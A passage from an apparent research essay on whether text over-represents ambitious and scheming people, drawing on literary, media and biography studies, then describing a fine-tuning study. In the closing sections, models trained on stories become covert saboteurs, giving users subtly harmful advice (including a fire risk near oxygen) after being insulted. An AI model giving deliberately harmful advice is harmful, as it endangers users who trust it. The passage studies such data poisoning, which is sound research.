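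Xu and colleagues also relied on GPT-4 to choose the decisions, write the questions and sort the motives. Ten students checked the questions for quality, and the researchers kept only those that scored well. That check is useful, but a question can be sensible even if GPT-4 picked an unusual decision to ask about. Language models can also miscount characters. When Mian and colleagues used a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, to count the characters in *Pride and Prejudice*, it often left out minor ones. If GPT-4 does the same, its list of "key characters" will include too few minor characters, such as servants.

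A decision can be extreme without being about power. One of the questions concerns Jean Valjean, the escaped convict of *Les Misérables*, who has become a respected mayor under another name. When a court is about to convict an innocent man who looks like him, Valjean goes there and gives himself up. GPT-4 classifies this decision under values. The wrong answers, meant to be plausible for an arbitrary person, are to keep quiet, to persuade the innocent man to run away, and to look for a legal loophole that would save them both, which is probably what most people would try first.

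Novels may exaggerate how far people will go for their principles while being fairly accurate about how many people want power. A model that absorbed this would not be greedy, but it might take principles too far and think that a decent person who discovers a wrong ought to sacrifice everything to put it right. That belief would be worrying in an assistant with access to someone's email.

Sorting decisions one at a time can also hide a character's gradual rise to power. Another example in the paper is Michael Corleone of *The Godfather*, who decides to kill his father's enemy. The stated reasons are revenge and the discovery that the police are working with the other side. He doesn't seem to want power at all at that moment, but the decision starts his rise to head of a crime family.

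### How much schemers talk

Scheming is easier to identify than ambition, at least on the stage, because theatre companies once treated the schemer as a standard role. Krautter and Pagel (2024), in *The Schemer in German Drama*, searched handbooks and literary histories for characters whom scholars had called schemers. They found 50 among the 848 characters in 38 German plays of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, or about 6%.

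They then trained a program to tell schemers from other characters by features such as how much they speak, when they appear and what they talk about. It misclassified only one schemer. The correctly classified schemers spoke an average of 13.3% of the words in their play, compared with 2.5% for the correctly classified other characters. The second figure is too low for other characters as a whole because it omits the talkative ones whom the program misclassified as schemers. If all 50 schemers average 13.3%, they speak about 17.5% of the words across the 38 plays, which leaves the other 798 characters an average of about 3.9% of their play. A schemer's average share is therefore about 3.4 times the average for other characters.

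This is a rare case where part of the skew can be measured. A writer can over-represent a kind of person in two ways: by putting more of them in the cast, and by giving them more to say once they are there. The worked example in the discussion of writers' selection assumed that an extreme person gets 200 times the coverage of anybody else, and a factor of 3.4 is a long way short of that. Most of the 200 would have to come from casting. If one real person in a thousand were a schemer (an invented figure, as before), a cast with 6% schemers would over-represent them about 63 times, and

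63 × 3.4 ≈ 210.

So the invented 200 was not absurd, at least for plays like these. But 6% is too high for drama in general, because Krautter and Pagel chose only plays that contained a schemer. On the other hand, the scholars they relied on may have missed some schemers in them.

The 3.4 figure also has less to do with scheming than it seems to. Characters the program misclassified as schemers spoke 12.6% of the words, almost as much as the real schemers. Schemers therefore seem to speak about as much as other leading characters. Authors give leading characters plenty of words whether they are plotters or worried fathers, so schemers get extra attention only to the extent that authors give them leading roles.

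Not all schemers are ambitious either. Krautter and Pagel note that schemes can serve good purposes, that servants often start them, and that the motive may be envy, hatred or jealousy. Their main example is Marinelli, a chamberlain in Lessing's *Emilia Galotti*, who plots to stop Emilia's wedding because his prince, who already rules a principality, is in love with her.

### Jobs on the screen

Ambition often shows in a career, so occupations might serve as a substitute for motives, and data on them are plentiful. In *Representation of professions in entertainment media*, Baruah, Somandepalli and Narayanan (2021) searched the English subtitles of about 136,000 films, television episodes and other titles from 1950 to 2017. They searched for nearly 11,000 job titles and used software to remove false matches, such as "cobbler" when it meant the dessert. In a hand-checked sample of 200 matches,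 94% of those the software accepted did refer to a job, but it missed 22% of the real ones. The final count was 3.66 million mentions of jobs.

Film mentions of management occupations as a group fell over the period, whereas one might expect them to rise if films were becoming more interested in power. This group includes many political offices. Mentions of senators, governors and mayors fell, although mentions of congressmen and congresswomen rose. Mentions of military occupations, including field marshals and admirals, also fell. The three groups that rose were computing and mathematics, the sciences, and a mixed group of arts, sports and media.

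These are trends, and a group whose mentions are declining can still have far more than its share. Baruah and colleagues compared mentions with employment, using American figures from 1999 to 2017. In 14 of 22 occupational groups, mentions tended to rise or fall along with the group's share of jobs. They take this as support for the idea that the media mirror society, but the support is fairly weak, since a coin tossed 22 times comes up heads at least 14 times about once in seven tries. More importantly, this kind of correlation only measures whether mentions and jobs change together. If films mentioned spies a thousand times as often as the number of real spies would justify, and both the mentions and the number of real spies fell by half, the correlation would be perfect.

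Totals for a group of occupations also obscure differences within it. Mentions of both programmers and hackers increased, for example, but mentions of hackers increased more. A model that learned about computing from films would correctly represent the field as growing but might misrepresent what people in it do.

The subtitles support one part of the optimist's case, that a model can use context to predict what sort of people will appear. Baruah and colleagues found that genre is a good predictor of which jobs are mentioned. Lieutenants and soldiers appear more often in action and war films and less often in romances. Senators, mayors and presidents appear more often in thrillers and news programs.

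Even a perfect count of jobs would not show what the people in them want, because a greedy surgeon and a kind one count the same. Baruah and colleagues cite older studies in which researchers watched films and judged the characters. Flores found that most of the doctors in 131 films were greedy and uncaring. Pautz looked at more than 200 police officers in 34 films and found most of them good, hard-working and competent. The subtitle figures count mentions of jobs, not characters, so they can include a line in which somebody says they ought to see a doctor.

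### Who gets a biography, and who stays in the news

Biography is more selective than film. In *A cross-verified database of notable people* (2022), Laouenan and colleagues combined several editions of Wikipedia with its sister database Wikidata to identify 2.29 million individuals from 3500 BC to 2018, which they estimate is one in 43,000 of all the people who have ever lived. They grouped these individuals by field, including leadership, culture, science and sport. Rulers, politicians, generals and footballers are all far more common in the database than in the general population, but the footballers' entries, like newspaper stories about them, seldom describe their drive.

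The database is more helpful for estimating how many driven people writers leave out. The figure of one in 43,000 implies that almost 100 billion people have lived. If one in a thousand of them was an extreme goal-driven agent, there have been nearly 100 million such people. Even if everybody in the database were one, which they clearly aren't, it would contain only 2.3% of them. The rest have no entry, which fits the earlier point that most driven people may be obscure. Much of biographers' apparent preference for ambition may be a preference for success.

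In the news, attention also stays with people who already have it. In *Only 15 Minutes?* (2013), van de Rijt and colleagues tracked people's names through a large collection of English-language media. They found rapid turnover only among the least-covered people, whose names appeared a few times and then disappeared. More famous people kept roughly the same level of coverage for decades, even in entertainment, where one might expect fame to be short.

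Twenty years of newspapers therefore give a model many articles about the same few thousand people. It is unclear how much this distorts the model's picture of everyone else. Ten thousand articles about one president may mostly teach a model about that president, since they name their subject. People who watch the news don't conclude that their neighbors live like presidents. The distortion would be worse if the articles taught the model a general lesson about how adults pursue goals, and counting names can't show which of these happens.

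### What ordinary people say they want

Surveys of values provide the best available baseline, though an imperfect one. In *Value Hierarchies Across Cultures* (2001), Schwartz and Bardi compared how people rated values as guiding principles in their lives, using representative or nearly representative samples from 13 nations, schoolteachers from 56 and students from 54. Nearly everywhere, benevolence (caring for the people one is close to), self-direction and universalism ranked highest, and power, tradition and stimulation ranked lowest. In the typical ranking, power was last of the ten values. The European Social Survey has asked a shorter set of Schwartz's questions every two years since 2002, and power usually ranks at or near the bottom there too.

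Schwartz's "power" means status, wealth and authority over others. Ambition in the everyday sense mostly belongs to a different value, achievement, which includes "ambitious" as one of its items and came out in the middle of the ranking. So people say that they care moderately about doing well and very little about being in charge. The claim that text exaggerates "ambition" combines the two, but text could easily exaggerate one a lot and the other only a little. For example, a newspaper full of athletes would exaggerate achievement, but it would take one full of politicians to exaggerate power.

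Values also come far ahead of power in the motives Xu and colleagues report. The resemblance is mildly reassuring, but the two measure different things. A person can rank power last and still accept a promotion. People may also be reluctant to tell an interviewer that they want to dominate others, whereas a novelist can say this of a character.

Another difficulty is that Schwartz and Bardi report averages, which are little help in studying the small number of extreme people the objection concerns. Power could come last in a country's average whether one person in a hundred there would do nearly anything to get it or nobody would.

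No published study seems to have measured drive in characters and in real people on the same scale. Readers have rated the motives of characters in Victorian novels, which are relevant to drive, but there are no matching ratings of the readers' own acquaintances. The largest set of ratings, used in *Archetypometrics of 'Friends'* (Zhang, Prama and colleagues, 2026), covers 2,000 characters from 341 films and television series. Each character is rated on 464 pairs of opposite traits, such as uninspiring and charismatic, with a 101-point scale between the two. Six dimensions, with names like Fool–Hero, Angel–Demon and Traditionalist–Adventurer, account for about three quarters of the variation.

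With such a scale, somebody could ask people to rate their colleagues and compare the distribution of those ratings with the distribution for characters. The website that collected the character ratings already comes fairly close, because it runs a quiz in which visitors rate themselves on similar scales and learn which character they most resemble. A comparison using the quiz results would need care, since they are self-ratings by people who enjoy character quizzes, but it would still be better than anything available now.

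The *Friends* study also shows that not all popular fiction is about obsessive characters like Captain Ahab. The show ran for ten seasons, and its six main characters hardly differ on the Angel–Demon dimension because it makes all of them sympathetic.

### How much of the training text is about such people

These counts cover only stories, biographies and news, but language models are also trained on many other kinds of text. The leading developers no longer say what their training text contains, but some older breakdowns are public. The table gives the breakdowns for GPT-3, from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown and colleagues, 2020), for an open training set described in *The Pile* (Gao and colleagues, 2020), and for Meta's first model in *LLaMA* (Touvron and colleagues, 2023).

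| Type of text | GPT-3 | The Pile | LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| General web pages | 82% | 28% | 82% |
| Books | 16% | 15% | 4.5% |
| Wikipedia | 3% | 1.5% | 4.5% |
| Code | not listed | 8% | 4.5% |
| Scientific papers and abstracts | not listed | 26% | 2.5% |
| Other | none | 21% | 2% |

A source's share of a model's training data depends on its size and on how often developers repeat it. GPT-3's training went through Wikipedia about 3.4 times and one of its two collections of books 1.9 times, but covered less than half of its largest collection of web pages. Developers gave books and encyclopedias extra weight because they considered them good writing. This probably also increased the share of driven people in the data.

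About one-third of the largest collection of books in the Pile was fiction, according to the journalist Alex Reisner, who examined its contents for *The Atlantic* in 2023. Together with the Pile's older novels, self-published novels and film subtitles (from the same source that Baruah and colleagues used), fiction makes up roughly 8% of the whole Pile, not counting any stories on ordinary web pages.

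The web pages are the largest unknown, since "general web pages" can include both war memoirs and lists of printer drivers. In *Organize the Web* (2025), Wettig and colleagues had a large language model label a sample of pages and trained small classifiers to imitate it, which reduced the compute needed to sort a very large crawl. Each page gets one of 24 topics, such as history, and one of 24 formats. Creative writing and news articles are separate formats from tutorials, user reviews, question-and-answer forums, product pages and reference articles. These categories are close to the division that the argument about ambition needs, but they don't identify the people who appear on the pages.

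Wettig and colleagues also show that common "quality" filters change the mix of topics and formats, often unintentionally. The share of fiction in a model's web text therefore depends on the filter, and a developer could choose to include less fiction or more practical advice.

A rough estimate for a corpus like the Pile can reuse the earlier worked example, with fiction's 8% in place of the invented fifth. The 17% for extreme people in fiction can stay, since schemers get about that much of the German plays. The share of extreme people in the whole corpus is then

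0.08 × 0.17 + 0.92 × 0.001 ≈ 0.0145,

or about 1.5%. With the earlier allowance for how often stories mention people, fiction contains about 26% of all mentions, and the share rises to 4.5%. News and biography would add to this. A corpus like LLaMA's, with fewer books, would have less.

By this estimate, extreme people are over-represented by a factor of 15 to 45. But that factor depends heavily on the one-in-a-thousand figure, which nobody has measured. If obsessive restaurateurs and similar people were common enough to make the true proportion one in fifty, the same calculation with the higher share of mentions would give 5.9%, about three times the true proportion. That is about as large as the skew between men and women in the news.

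## How readers and authors judge ambitious characters

Counting words does not distinguish a conqueror the author admires from one the author wants readers to detest. If authors gave most of the ambition in their books to villains, a text predictor would learn that driven people are common, but also that others think badly of them. The fullest evidence on whether authors do this comes from a survey about Victorian novels.

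### Motives in Victorian novels

The literary scholars Joseph Carroll and Jonathan Gottschall and the psychologists John Johnson and Daniel Kruger put a questionnaire online about roughly 2,100 characters from 202 British novels, from Jane Austen's to E. M. Forster's. They recruited people through English departments and mailing lists on Victorian fiction. In *Graphing Jane Austen* (2012), they report that about 519 respondents completed 1,470 questionnaires on 435 of the characters.

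Each respondent picked a character and rated how much each of twelve motives mattered to that character. The motives were survival, routine work for a living, wealth, power, prestige, short-term romance, marriage, care of children and other relatives, making friends and allies, helping people outside the family, education or culture, and building, creating or discovering something. Respondents also rated the character's personality and their own feelings about the character, and classified the character as a protagonist, an antagonist, or a friend of one or the other. If several people rated the same character, the researchers averaged their scores and used the role the majority chose.

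The researchers then used factor analysis, which groups ratings that rise and fall together, to reduce the twelve motives to five factors. Social Dominance combined high ratings for wealth, power and prestige with low ratings for helping non-relatives. Constructive Effort combined education, creative work, friendship and helping non-relatives. The others were Romance, Subsistence (survival and routine work) and Nurture (mainly care of relatives).

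Scores on each factor show how many standard deviations a character is from the average character. In *Hierarchy in the Library* (2008), the team's first paper, Johnson and the others reported that antagonists averaged 0.88 on Social Dominance and protagonists −0.15. Carroll and colleagues later gave the averages for men and women separately:

| Factor | Male protagonists | Female protagonists | Male antagonists | Female antagonists |
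|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Dominance | −0.03 | −0.26 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Constructive Effort | 0.59 | 0.41 | −0.64 | −0.50 |
| Romance | −0.20 | 0.40 | −0.05 | −0.26 |
| Subsistence | 0.34 | −0.08 | 0.04 | −0.46 |
| Nurture | −0.11 | 0.34 | −0.61 | −0.14 |

So these novelists gave the pursuit of power mainly to their villains, as the researchers had predicted. Readers tended to dislike characters more when they scored higher on Social Dominance, which had a correlation of 0.44 with Dislike, a factor made up mostly of anger, disgust, contempt and fear of the character. That is substantial for this kind of research, though it accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in how much readers disliked characters.

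The two groups also overlap a good deal. If scores in both followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of one, a random antagonist would outscore a random protagonist on Social Dominance about three times in four. In the remaining pairs, the protagonist would care more about wealth and rank.

Heroes have ambitions too, but these mostly fall under Constructive Effort. Yet someone who gives up everything for a discovery is also an extreme goal-driven agent. Victor Frankenstein would score very high on creating something, although the same factor includes making friends, which would lower his overall score on it. If Victorian novels are typical, a model could learn from fiction that obsession with gaining a title is bad but obsession with finding a cure is rather noble.

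Male protagonists scored higher than any other group on Subsistence, a factor that includes both ordinary work and survival. This mildly supports the hopeful argument, because it suggests that heroes spend some of their time on ordinary work, as David Copperfield does when he learns shorthand. But a hero could also raise his score by escaping from a murderer.

The researchers had expected both protagonists and antagonists to hold readers' interest, but male protagonists scored below average on it, lower even than good minor male characters. Antagonists scored somewhat above average. Novelists can apparently make readers disapprove of a schemer and still want to read about him, so disapproval wouldn't necessarily reduce the amount of writing about schemers.

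### Kindness gets results

Psychologists often describe personality with five broad traits, including agreeableness (being warm and cooperative) and conscientiousness (being organized and persistent). Johnson, Carroll and colleagues (2011) analyzed the same ratings in *Portrayal of Personality in Victorian Novels* and concluded that the novelists mostly agreed with modern psychology but gave agreeableness too much weight.

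In modern research, conscientiousness is the trait most closely associated with achievement, but in the novels agreeableness partly overshadows it. Pacific Standard's *Victorian Novels Provide Timeless Psychological Insights* quotes the researchers as suggesting that the novelists were promoting "getting along over getting ahead". This exaggerates in the opposite direction from the one the objection describes. A model that treated these books as accurate would overestimate how often nice people succeed and might underestimate how often unpleasant people do.

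In modern surveys, men are more assertive and domineering than women, and women are more agreeable. The researchers found neither difference to be statistically significant among the Victorian characters. The novelists may have toned down their men or given their women more drive than real women had, or the sample may have been too small to detect a modest difference.

### What the ratings leave open

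These results don't show whether fictional characters are more driven than real people. The scores compare characters with one another, so the average would be zero even if every character in the sample were extremely greedy, and a hero at −0.15 could still be far more ambitious than anyone the respondents had met.

Another difficulty is that respondents chose which characters to rate. They rated about a fifth of them, presumably the ones they remembered. They completed 81 questionnaires on Elizabeth Bennet, but only one each on about half of the rated characters. The average excludes the characters nobody picked, including placid aunts and curates.

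Each respondent also reported both a character's motives and their own feelings about that character. Respondents who detested a character may have been more likely to call him power-hungry, which would inflate the correlation of 0.44. Some respondents may have known what the researchers hoped to find. One invitation, *Collective Research Project on the Construction of Characters in Victorian Novels*, was addressed to "Fellow Darwinians", and the team's theory was that stories help people to cooperate by making domineering behavior look bad.

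The team later published several papers and a book. The University of Missouri–St. Louis's *Articles from Website Questionnaire Study of Victorian Novels* lists six main items, all based on the same questionnaire, so they shouldn't count as six independent confirmations.

In *Perhaps I am not sufficiently evolved*, The Little Professor, a blogger who specializes in the period, agrees that mainstream Victorian novelists stigmatized dominance and praised self-sacrifice. But the blogger rejects the researchers' conclusion that the novels express an egalitarian ethos, because many of these novelists were horrified by equality, and their domineering characters are often the ones who want it.

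If that is right, some of what looks like a warning against ambition is a warning against rising above one's station. The questionnaire asked how much characters *sought* wealth, power and prestige. Mr. Darcy in *Pride and Prejudice* has a great estate and £10,000 a year, and has no need to seek any of them. A model could learn from such books that it is vulgar to chase power and perfectly respectable to have it. (Developers who want AI systems to accept human control might find the first half of that lesson quite convenient.)

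Other literatures may follow different patterns. *Personality Concepts in Early 20th-Century American Literature* examines the words for personality in F. Scott Fitzgerald's novels and finds that they group together quite differently from those in nineteenth-century English novels. The paper covers personality rather than approval of ambition, but this difference is a reason not to treat one canon as representative of fiction.

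### Becky Sharp and Heathcliff

Settling roles by majority works for most characters, but not for some of the most famous. Becky Sharp, in Thackeray's *Vanity Fair*, starts with no money and no family and lies and flirts her way into high society. By the survey's pattern she should be the antagonist, yet she is also the liveliest person in a book that Thackeray subtitled *A Novel without a Hero*. She loses her husband and her place in society through her scheming, but ends up with a comfortable income and a reputation for good works. She once reflects that she could be a good woman if she had five thousand a year, so by her own account she is a satisficer, although the income she would settle for is large.

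Heathcliff, in *Wuthering Heights*, is an extreme goal-driven agent. He spends about twenty years taking revenge on two families and gets possession of both their houses. Then, when he is ready to pull the houses down, he finds he no longer wants to, stops eating and dies. Emily Brontë makes the emptiness of his victory plain. Many people nevertheless know him as a great romantic lead, partly because of the 1939 film with Laurence Olivier, which leaves out the second half of the novel, where he does much of his harm.

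Two characters have little effect on an average over 435. But a training corpus includes films, summaries, essays and fan fiction as well as the novels, and people write far more about Heathcliff than about a typical villain. When they retell his story, they can include his passion but leave out his punishment.

### Plutarch's good and bad examples

Biographers have often presented ambitious men as models. Plutarch, a Greek who wrote around 100 AD, paired famous Greeks with famous Romans in his *Parallel Lives*. In his *Life of Aemilius Paulus*, he says he uses history as a mirror, trying to model his own life on the virtues of his subjects. Most of these men were generals and statesmen, and he meant most of the *Lives* to encourage imitation.

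Plutarch makes an exception for Mark Antony and Demetrius, a Macedonian king known as the Besieger of Cities. He opens his *Life of Demetrius* by explaining why readers might benefit from the lives of two bad men. A music teacher in Thebes showed his pupils good and bad flute-players and told them to play like the good ones and not like the bad. The Spartans forced their helots, or serfs, to get drunk at festivals to show young men what drunkenness was like. Plutarch thinks this was inhumane, but he accepts that people can learn from bad examples that already exist.

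Duff (2004) argues in *Plato, Tragedy, the Ideal Reader and Plutarch's Demetrios and Antony* that Plutarch was arguing with Plato. In the *Republic*, Plato wanted a future judge to grow up without any experience of bad characters and to study evil only later in life. Plutarch calls such innocence foolishness, but his answer depends on a good reader. He says the senses register black and white alike, while a skilled person uses reason to choose one thing and avoid another. Duff sees in this a contrast between casual readers, who absorb whatever they come across, and serious ones, who judge it.

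By this standard, pretraining is like very casual reading, because a model incurs the same kind of penalty for failing to predict a massacre as an act of mercy. Post-training, in which developers reward some answers and discourage others, is closer to the Theban music lesson.

Plutarch offers Demetrius and Antony as examples to avoid, but he doesn't portray them as wholly bad. He introduces them with Plato's remark that great natures produce great vices as well as great virtues. In *Comparison of Demetrius and Antony* he blames both for their own downfall, and *Folly and Dark Humor in the Life of Demetrius* (2011) argues that he uses humor to draw attention to Demetrius' moral failings and the ruin his "reckless ambition" caused. Yet Duff finds the tone of both *Lives*, especially Antony's, understanding and even admiring. Shakespeare later based *Antony and Cleopatra* largely on Plutarch's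 *Life of Antony*.

Even Plutarch's good examples have faults. Stadter argues in *Mirroring Virtue in Plutarch's Lives* that Plutarch expected readers to learn from weaknesses as well as strengths, and to decide for themselves what was admirable in a man like the dictator Sulla. Because Plutarch often praises and blames the same person, it is hard to count how many of the *Lives* are cautionary.

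Authors also disagree about the same conqueror. The philosopher Seneca, as Duff notes, named Alexander the Great and Julius Caesar among the men nobody should envy or imitate, because greed drove them to constant activity. Plutarch paired their *Lives* without any such warning. His *Life of Caesar* repeats a story that Caesar, while in Spain, read about Alexander and burst into tears because Alexander at his age had already ruled so many peoples and he himself had done nothing brilliant. Suetonius instead has Caesar sigh in front of a statue of Alexander, and sets the scene earlier in his career, so the details are doubtful. Still, ancient writers found it believable that a man would read about a conqueror and feel he was falling behind.

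Counting the morals of many stories about driven people could show whether warnings or praise are more common. Hobson, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Story Morals*, used GPT-4 to extract morals from folktales, novels, films, news and personal stories, and found that its answers were reasonably close to those people gave. Researchers could use the same method for this count, though they would have to decide how to classify hard cases such as Antony.

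### Antiheroes and founders

Modern audiences often enjoy characters they don't approve of. *When Good Characters Do Bad Things* (Krakowiak and Oliver, 2012) reports that people liked morally ambiguous characters less than good ones but found their stories just as absorbing and suspenseful. This resembles the Victorian result on interest, though the method and audience were different.

Readers' resemblance to a character also seems to affect how they judge it. Krause and Rucker (2020), in *Can Bad Be Good?*, used data from a website where people take personality quizzes and become fans of fictional characters. Users tended to favor villains who shared their own traits. The psychologists suggest that fiction lets people explore a darker version of themselves without thinking less of themselves. Being a fan of a villain is still very different from copying one.

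Biographies of company founders get an equally mixed reception. Walter Isaacson's *Steve Jobs* (2011) describes the head of Apple as a brilliant maker of products who was often cruel to the people around him. The journalist Ben Austen reported in *Wired* in 2012 that some businesspeople had taken the book as encouragement to be more demanding, while others had resolved to spend more time with their families. According to John Carreyrou's *Bad Blood* (2018), employees at Theranos, a blood-testing company that later collapsed in fraud, noticed its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, imitating different periods of Jobs's career and thought they could tell from this which chapter of Isaacson's book she had reached.

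Some authors intend a warning and find that readers ignore it. Michael Lewis's *Liar's Poker* (1989) describes his three years at an investment bank. In *The End*, Lewis (2008) writes that he had hoped some bright student who wanted to be an oceanographer would read the book, turn down a job offer from Morgan Stanley and go to sea. Six months after the book came out, he was "knee-deep in letters" from students at Ohio State who had read it as a manual and wanted more secrets about Wall Street.

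Lewis's story is poor evidence, because students who wanted to get into banking had much more reason to write to him than those the book had put off. He was also recalling his intentions almost twenty years later, and he admits that he had no great agenda beyond telling a remarkable tale. Wang, in *Liar's Poker, by Michael Lewis*, doesn't believe Lewis meant the book as a warning. Wang objects that Lewis could have dwelt on the misery of long hours at a desk, but filled the book with clever people, funny insults and piles of cash. If Wang is right, the students may have understood the book correctly.

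### Measured imitation

Brazilian television provides much better evidence that people imitate the characters they see, though it concerns family size rather than ambition. *Soap Operas and Fertility* (La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea, 2008) examined 115 soap operas that the Globo network broadcast between 1965 and 1999. Among the main female characters aged 50 or under, 72% had no children and 21% had one. At 1970 birth rates, real Brazilian women would have had an average of 5.8 children.

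Globo's signal reached different parts of the country in different years, so La Ferrara and colleagues could compare areas before and after it arrived. Governments often awarded television licenses as political favors, which makes it less likely that the network simply expanded where birth rates were already falling. Between 1980 and 1991, coverage lowered a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year by about 0.6 percentage points, or 6% of the average. That is about the same effect as two more years of schooling. The effect was larger among poorer and less educated households. It was absent in women under 25 and strongest in those aged 35 to 44, so the programs seem to have led women to stop having children sooner rather than to start later.

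Several checks support a causal reading. Births did not start to fall in an area until Globo arrived there, and its arrival in a neighboring area had no effect. A rival network that relied on imported programs, which Brazilians generally didn't see as realistic pictures of their own society, had no significant effect either. The decline was larger among women close in age to that year's heroines. Parents also took baby names from the shows: according to Urban Demographics' *Media Exposure and Reproductive Behavior* (2013), which quotes the study, the chance that a main character's name was among an area's twenty most popular was about 33% where Globo's signal was available and 8.5% where it wasn't. The version La Ferrara and colleagues published in an economics journal in 2012 reaches the same main conclusions.

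The skew on the screen was enormous, but the change in behavior was modest. If the effect lasted from age 15 to 49, it would amount to

35 × 0.006 ≈ 0.2

children per woman. The national birth rate fell by 2.9 children per woman between 1970 and 1991. The effect on actual viewers was probably larger, because La Ferrara and colleagues measured whether an area had the signal and not who was watching. Only 8% of households owned a television in 1970, though 81% did by 1991. Even so, Brazilians clearly did not come to live like the women in soap operas, who almost never had two children.

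Readers had plenty of other information about family life from their own relatives and neighbors. A language model has no relatives or neighbors to learn from, but it does have forum posts and other ordinary writing, which may serve a similar purpose.

*Role Models in Movies* (Riley, 2022) reports an experiment more closely related to ambition. Ugandan students about to take national exams were randomly assigned to watch either a fantasy film or *Queen of Katwe*, about a girl from a Kampala slum who becomes a chess champion. Those who saw *Queen of Katwe* did better in their exams, and girls and weaker students benefited most. So a driven character can make viewers try harder, at least for a while, when the character comes from their own country and the film plainly admires her. But passing an exam is a fairly modest ambition, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether people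 would copy a tycoon or a general.

### Whether warnings work on people

The Brazilian heroines and the chess champion were attractive examples, so neither study can show what happens when an author disapproves of a character. Lee, Talwar and colleagues (2014) tested this with children aged three to seven in *Can Classic Moral Stories Promote Honesty in Children?* An experimenter told each child not to peek at a toy, left the child alone with it, then returned, read the child a story and asked whether the child had peeked. *Pinocchio* and *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, in which liars suffer, made the children no more honest than a story unrelated to lying. Children were more honest after hearing the tale of George Washington, who is praised for admitting that he cut down his father's cherry tree. When the researchers rewrote that story to stress the bad consequences of lying, it no longer made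 children more honest.

Some warnings given in person have backfired. In "Scared Straight" programs, which began in the United States in the 1970s, young people at risk of crime visit prisons, where inmates describe how badly their lives have gone. Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and colleagues (2013) reviewed nine randomized trials and concluded that the visits were worse than doing nothing, because young people who went were more likely to offend afterward than those who didn't.

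Stories can also affect what people think is normal without changing what they think is right. In *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media*, Paluck (2009) had Rwandan communities listen for a year to a radio soap opera about either reconciliation or health. The reconciliation drama did little to change listeners' personal beliefs, but it changed their views of how people in their society behave and ought to behave, as well as some of their own behavior. Stories about ambition could have the same effect. Readers of many novels that condemn schemers may also come to believe that schemers are common, and become more guarded or ruthless because they expect others to scheme. A language model's picture of people would include this belief about how common schemers are, and novelists' disapproval of schemers would not correct it.

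## Experiments that train models on stories about human characters

Researchers who work on language models can write stories themselves, train a model on them, and compare it with a copy trained on different stories, whereas La Ferrara and colleagues had to study existing Brazilian soap operas. *Story Imprinting*, from September 2026, reports the most direct experiments of this kind. The Assistant picked up habits, tastes and opinions from human characters, and more so from characters who resembled it. None of the stories concerned ambition, so applying the results to stories about conquerors and obsessive heroes is an inference.

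### Planting a habit in a story

The researchers had a language model write each story in two steps. It first wrote a conversation between two people, such as John, who wants comments on a draft, and Alex, who helps him. It then added narration around the dialogue. The stories average 500 to 1,000 words, depending on the experiment, and have hardly any plot.

One type of character in each set has an odd habit, which the researchers call a tracer. For example, whenever John tells Alex not to do something, Alex starts mentioning facts about bees. The researchers chose odd habits because a more ordinary change, such as a model becoming chattier, could have come either from the characters or from some other effect of the training. A model that starts mentioning bees when a user tells it not to do something almost certainly got the idea from the stories.

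The researchers then fine-tuned two finished models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Moonshot's Kimi-K2.6, by training each further on a small set of examples. In each example, a user asks for a story about two named people and the Assistant replies with the whole story. The request never mentions the habit.

In the main test, another model plays an ordinary user who chats with the Assistant about, say, bathroom tiles or a weekend in Rome, and at some point tells it not to do something. A judge model then scores the Assistant's replies for unprompted bee facts. To show up in this test, the habit has to carry over from a person in a story to the Assistant itself, in a conversation that has nothing to do with stories.

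### Sabotage after an insult

In the first experiment, the habit was more malicious. A knowledgeable helper gives good advice until the other person insults them, then stays outwardly friendly but gives subtly harmful advice. The researchers made three sets of 6,000 stories, containing 0, 100 and 2,000 of these sabotage stories respectively. In the other stories, both people are polite and the advice is good.

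The stories were about everyday matters such as planning a trip. Many of the test conversations were about higher-stakes problems, such as insulin doses or a circuit breaker that keeps tripping. The model playing the user didn't know what behavior the researchers were looking for. After training on the set with 100 sabotage stories (1.7% of the total), GPT-4.1 gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with a rude user and in none with a polite one. After training on benign stories alone, the rates were 0.9% and 0%. Kimi-K2.6 gave harmful advice to rude users 5% of the time after training on benign stories alone, 18.6% with 100 sabotage stories and 59.9% with 2,000.

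Some of the bad advice from the Kimi models without sabotage training looked more like giving in than malice. The Assistant had taken the insult as a rejection of its earlier, safer advice and backed down. Giving in could also have inflated the results for the models trained on sabotage, so the researchers ran a stricter test. In one version, the user mentions using supplemental oxygen in the evenings while reading. The user later calls the Assistant a stupid robot with a dull writing style, then asks whether to read by an LED candle or a scented wax one. The user hasn't expressed a preference, so recommending the wax candle wouldn't be giving in.

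Across four such scenarios, GPT-4.1 trained on 2,000 sabotage stories recommended the dangerous option to rude users between 8% and 64% of the time. The version trained on 100 almost never did. Some of the 16% in the first test may therefore come from a model trying to placate an angry user. The experiment shows clearly that a large dose of sabotage stories can make the Assistant a saboteur, but the evidence that 1.7% is enough is weaker. (Kimi trained on 100 stories did recommend the dangerous option 3% to 22% of the time, though in one scenario the version trained only on benign stories also did so fairly often.)

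Insults were rare and appeared only in the sabotage stories, so every helper who received one became a saboteur. The 1.7% is therefore not directly comparable to the earlier rough estimate that extreme goal-driven agents make up 1.5% to 4.5% of a training corpus. Novels would need a similarly reliable pattern to have a similar effect, and they may have one, since plots favor characters who don't give up. If so, how regularly likable characters respond to a setback by trying harder may matter more than the overall share of driven people in text.

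### Preferences that no character states

In a second experiment, the helper gives equally good advice on spreadsheets and emotional support and never states a preference, and only the narration hints at one. In one story, a man asks Reese about a spreadsheet, and Reese's fingers pause "as though the mention of ranges had turned the air viscous". Two other models checked the stories, and the researchers discarded any in which the narrator named the preference outright.

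They then asked Kimi repeatedly which of two tasks it would rather do. It chose the spreadsheet task 66% of the time after stories in which the helper seemed to like spreadsheets, 43% after stories with neutral narration, and 16% after stories in which the helper seemed to dislike them. The training also changed its preferences between tasks that the stories never mentioned. Kimi chose logic puzzles over recommending comforting films and books 61% of the time after the stories about liking spreadsheets, and 32% after the stories about disliking them. A version of the experiment with Latin and botany gave similar results.

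Novelists often reveal ambition in the same way. A deputy may serve a minister loyally throughout a novel while the narrator keeps mentioning how he looks at the minister's chair. If the experiment is a good guide, a model trained on such a novel could learn the deputy's longing for the job as well as his loyal service. However, the experiment measured only a choice between answers A and B, and choosing an answer that expresses a preference for the minister's job falls far short of plotting to get it.

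### The affinity effect
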